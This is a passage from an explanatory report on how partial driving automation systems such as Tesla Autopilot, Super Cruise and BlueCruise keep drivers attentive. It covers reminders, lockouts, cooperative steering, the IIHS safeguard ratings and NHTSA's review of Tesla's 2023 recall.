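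The evidence from drivers' glances is more mixed. Around first-stage reminders, glances down or over the shoulder increased by nine percentage points over the month, while glances at the central screen fell by eight. Drivers had mostly replaced looking at the screen with looking elsewhere inside the car, so the share of time they spent looking at the road can have changed only a little. The screen showed useful information, such as speed and whether Autopilot was on, and drivers may have missed some of it by looking there less.

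The silent reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it, while time looking at the screen rose from 12% to 32%. Over a three-second reminder, that adds about 0.6 seconds of looking at the screen. But a driver looking down at a phone could miss a silent icon. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which drivers were more likely to respond to alerts that engaged several senses at once.

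*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, IIHS's summary of this study and one with Volvos, emphasises the less favourable interpretation. Mueller and colleagues accept both, concluding that drivers found "windows of opportunity" for other activities and that, because drivers can learn the rules, better safeguards could teach them safer habits.

The study doesn't show how attentive drivers became over a whole trip, because the researchers analysed only each reminder and the ten seconds before and after it. No group drove without reminders, so the researchers couldn't test whether drivers would have relaxed even more without them. Part of the change may also have come from drivers getting used to the car, which was as new to them as Autopilot was. In 42 of the 72 escalated cases, the researchers could not see where drivers were looking, often because of darkness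 or sunglasses.

### Slowing down and locking out

Some cars slow down or stop if the driver does not respond to any alert. This reduces the force of a collision if the driver has fallen ill or asleep, and gives a driver who is ignoring the alerts a reason to respond. Most systems keep steering the car within its lane as it slows. A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, which is one reason some manufacturers have the car call for help.

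A lockout then makes the automation unavailable, sometimes until the driver restarts the car. It works partly by preventing misuse, and it may deter drivers from ignoring alerts on later trips. Mueller and colleagues say that many regular users find reminders only mildly annoying but dislike lockouts much more.

In the Tesla study, lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks. The fall mostly reflects a change in one driver, who accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Ten of the 14 drivers had none, so the fall is not strong evidence that lockouts deter drivers in general. It is still encouraging that this one driver, who misused the system more persistently than anyone else, learned to respond sooner.

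Drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on in five of the 16 trips with a lockout, twice within two seconds. Mueller and colleagues suggest the drivers may have missed or misunderstood the message that Autopilot was unavailable. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared, so some may have thought they were already complying.

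Lockouts also happen outside such studies. CBT News reports that about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users in an IIHS survey said a lockout had at some point switched the system off and kept it from restarting. Owners may have used the system for years before this happened, so the figure doesn't conflict with four drivers out of 14 in a month.

### Steering together

Reminders come after a driver seems to have stopped paying attention. Manufacturers could instead keep drivers involved through cooperative steering, which lets them steer within the lane without switching off the automation. Of the systems in the IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, Ford's and Nissan's allowed this, while Tesla's and GM's did not.

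IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than owners of other systems to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when overtaking a pickup truck and trailer that hugged the lane line. They were 48% less likely to say so when the trailer had been weaving. The two groups gave similar answers about their hands for a clear, empty road.

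Each group included a system that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not, so hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Owners' knowledge of their systems doesn't explain it well either, because most believed that their system was cooperative whether or not it was. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers intervene less when they have to reactivate the system each time.

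However, owners of different makes may differ in other ways, and their answers were only predictions. Even if the design keeps more hands on the wheel, the Volvo experiments give little reason to expect this alone to make drivers brake or steer for an obstacle in time.

### Traffic messages read aloud

Spoken messages might help drivers respond to a hazard and also make a monotonous drive more stimulating. In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities with 39 people in a driving simulator. Each person drove the route twice, once with text messages on electronic road signs and once with the same messages also read aloud in the car. The two drives took about 90 minutes in total. The car controlled its speed but participants steered, so this was Level 1 automation, although the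 paper refers to partial automation.

Participants drove in the right lane and had to take control when a sign warned of roadworks in that lane 100 metres ahead, but otherwise leave the automation on. They responded an average of 158 metres before the sign when they heard the message, compared with 67 metres when they could only read it. At 110 km/h, the speed limit on the straight sections, a car covers those 91 metres in about three seconds. Participants were also slightly better at telling critical messages from harmless ones when they heard them. Much of the gain in distance came from the study's design, because the recording began 250 metres before the sign, when the text was still too far away to read. A real warning system could also play its message before drivers can read the sign.

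To measure whether the messages kept people alert at other times, Pi-Ruano and colleagues had drivers brake when the car in front slowed down. The spoken messages made no clear difference to how quickly drivers responded. Those who had the spoken messages in their first drive were faster than the others, at 1.8 seconds compared with 2.15, but they were just as fast in their second drive, without the messages. Pi-Ruano and colleagues think the messages may have had a lasting effect on alertness. But the two groups may have differed from the start, since their answers to a questionnaire before the drive showed that one group was more prone to mind-wandering.

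The brain recordings are inconclusive. People who heard the spoken messages in their second drive had stronger alpha waves, a sign of lower alertness, than in their first drive, but fatigue could have outweighed a benefit from the messages. The other group's alpha waves did not differ clearly between the drives. The messages did not change how much people in either group said their minds had wandered.

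Spoken messages are therefore a promising way to announce known hazards, but this experiment is weak evidence that they maintain vigilance. They also can't help with a silent failure, because neither the car nor the road authority has detected a hazard to announce.

### Training about system limits

The Tesla study also indicates the limits of training. Its drivers received half an hour of instruction in a parked car and an hour of practice on the road, but nine of the 16 lockouts came in the first week after that training. Everyone had the same training, so the study can't show whether untrained drivers would have done worse. The Volvo track experiments, in which some drivers crashed despite clear instructions, had no uninstructed group either.

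Training is most likely to help when a driver holds a specific false belief. Many Tesla and GM owners thought lane centring would continue after they steered within the lane, and Mueller and colleagues report that many owners misunderstand lockouts, including some whose own cars have them. A short demonstration could correct either mistake. Drivers who know that the car may not brake for a stopped vehicle have a different problem, which is to keep acting on that knowledge after months in which the car has braked every time.

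### What the institute's ratings reward

The IIHS protocol scores these countermeasures. For a good rating on attention reminders, a car must alert the driver through two senses within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. Within 20 seconds it must add a third kind of alert or start an emergency slowdown. For a good rating on emergency procedures, it must start slowing down within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive.

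At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in 10 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35. The time budget in the motorway example was 3.6 seconds, so even a system with a good rating may give its first alert too late for a vehicle that has just come into view. Some systems are much quicker than the limit. When the test driver looked away while holding the foam block, Lexus Teammate gave an audible and visual alert after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven of the 14 systems did not give both kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

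Each system collects penalty points in seven categories. Up to 9 points earns a good overall rating, 10 to 29 an acceptable one and 30 to 49 a marginal one, and anything higher is poor. The category ratings below come from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, and the totals add up the penalty points in the protocol, including those for three smaller categories:

| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Total points | Overall rating |
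|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | 21 | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Good | 46 | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 73 | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 130 | Poor |

The overall rating does not reliably show how well a system monitors drivers. Ford scored better than GM on monitoring but worse overall. A system rated poor for safety features, which include requiring seat belts and automatic emergency braking, loses 50 points, which is enough to make its overall rating poor.

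BlueCruise's good rating for reminders also depends on the institute's test, in which the driver looks away and stays disengaged. The test does not measure what happens when a driver repeatedly looks up for a moment. A test with repeated four-second glances would have been closer to what the San Antonio driver did. The institute rated the Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model involved in both BlueCruise crashes.

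IIHS said in March 2024 that it expected rapid improvements. In January 2026 its ratings page still listed the same 14 systems, in cars no newer than the 2024 model year. The page also lists a requirement that was not in the 2024 guidelines, that the system must prevent drivers from using the automation above 80 mph (129 km/h). The IIHS news list from 12 May to 27 October 2026 includes no new safeguard ratings. Manufacturers may have since improved their systems through software updates, so the published ratings are weak evidence about a car bought in late 2026.

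### Federal rules and the Tesla recall

IIHS can influence buyers but cannot order changes, and the NTSB can only make recommendations. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to work with SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and then to make them compulsory. In 2026 it replaced those requests and called directly for a requirement.

NHTSA can also act through recalls when it suspects a safety defect. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) traces Tesla's December 2023 recall to an investigation of crashes, driver behaviour and the car's controls. In its defect report, as quoted by NHTSA, Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla still said it did not agree with the agency's analysis, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards on over 2 million*.

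Tesla's remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers used Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, away from controlled-access highways or near traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would temporarily lose access to Autosteer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received the remedy by January 2026. That figure doesn't measure whether drivers supervise better with the update.

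NHTSA had already opened a query on 25 April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It did so partly because cars that had received the update were involved in at least 20 crashes, as reported in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Another reason was that NHTSA could not find a difference in when warnings began before and after the update when it tested with the cabin camera obscured. The agency also opened the query because part of the remedy required drivers to opt in and let them reverse it, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024).

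The opt-in is the clearest weakness, because the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot can decline that part of the remedy. The camera test suggests that the update did not make warnings start sooner for a driver who covers the camera, but it can't show what happened when the camera had a clear view. The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash, but not whether crashes became rarer. To work that out, NHTSA would need to know how many miles drivers travelled on Autopilot before and after the update, and how many of the crashes an attentive driver could have avoided. The IIHS ratings don't measure the update's effect, because the institute tested Tesla software from before the recall.
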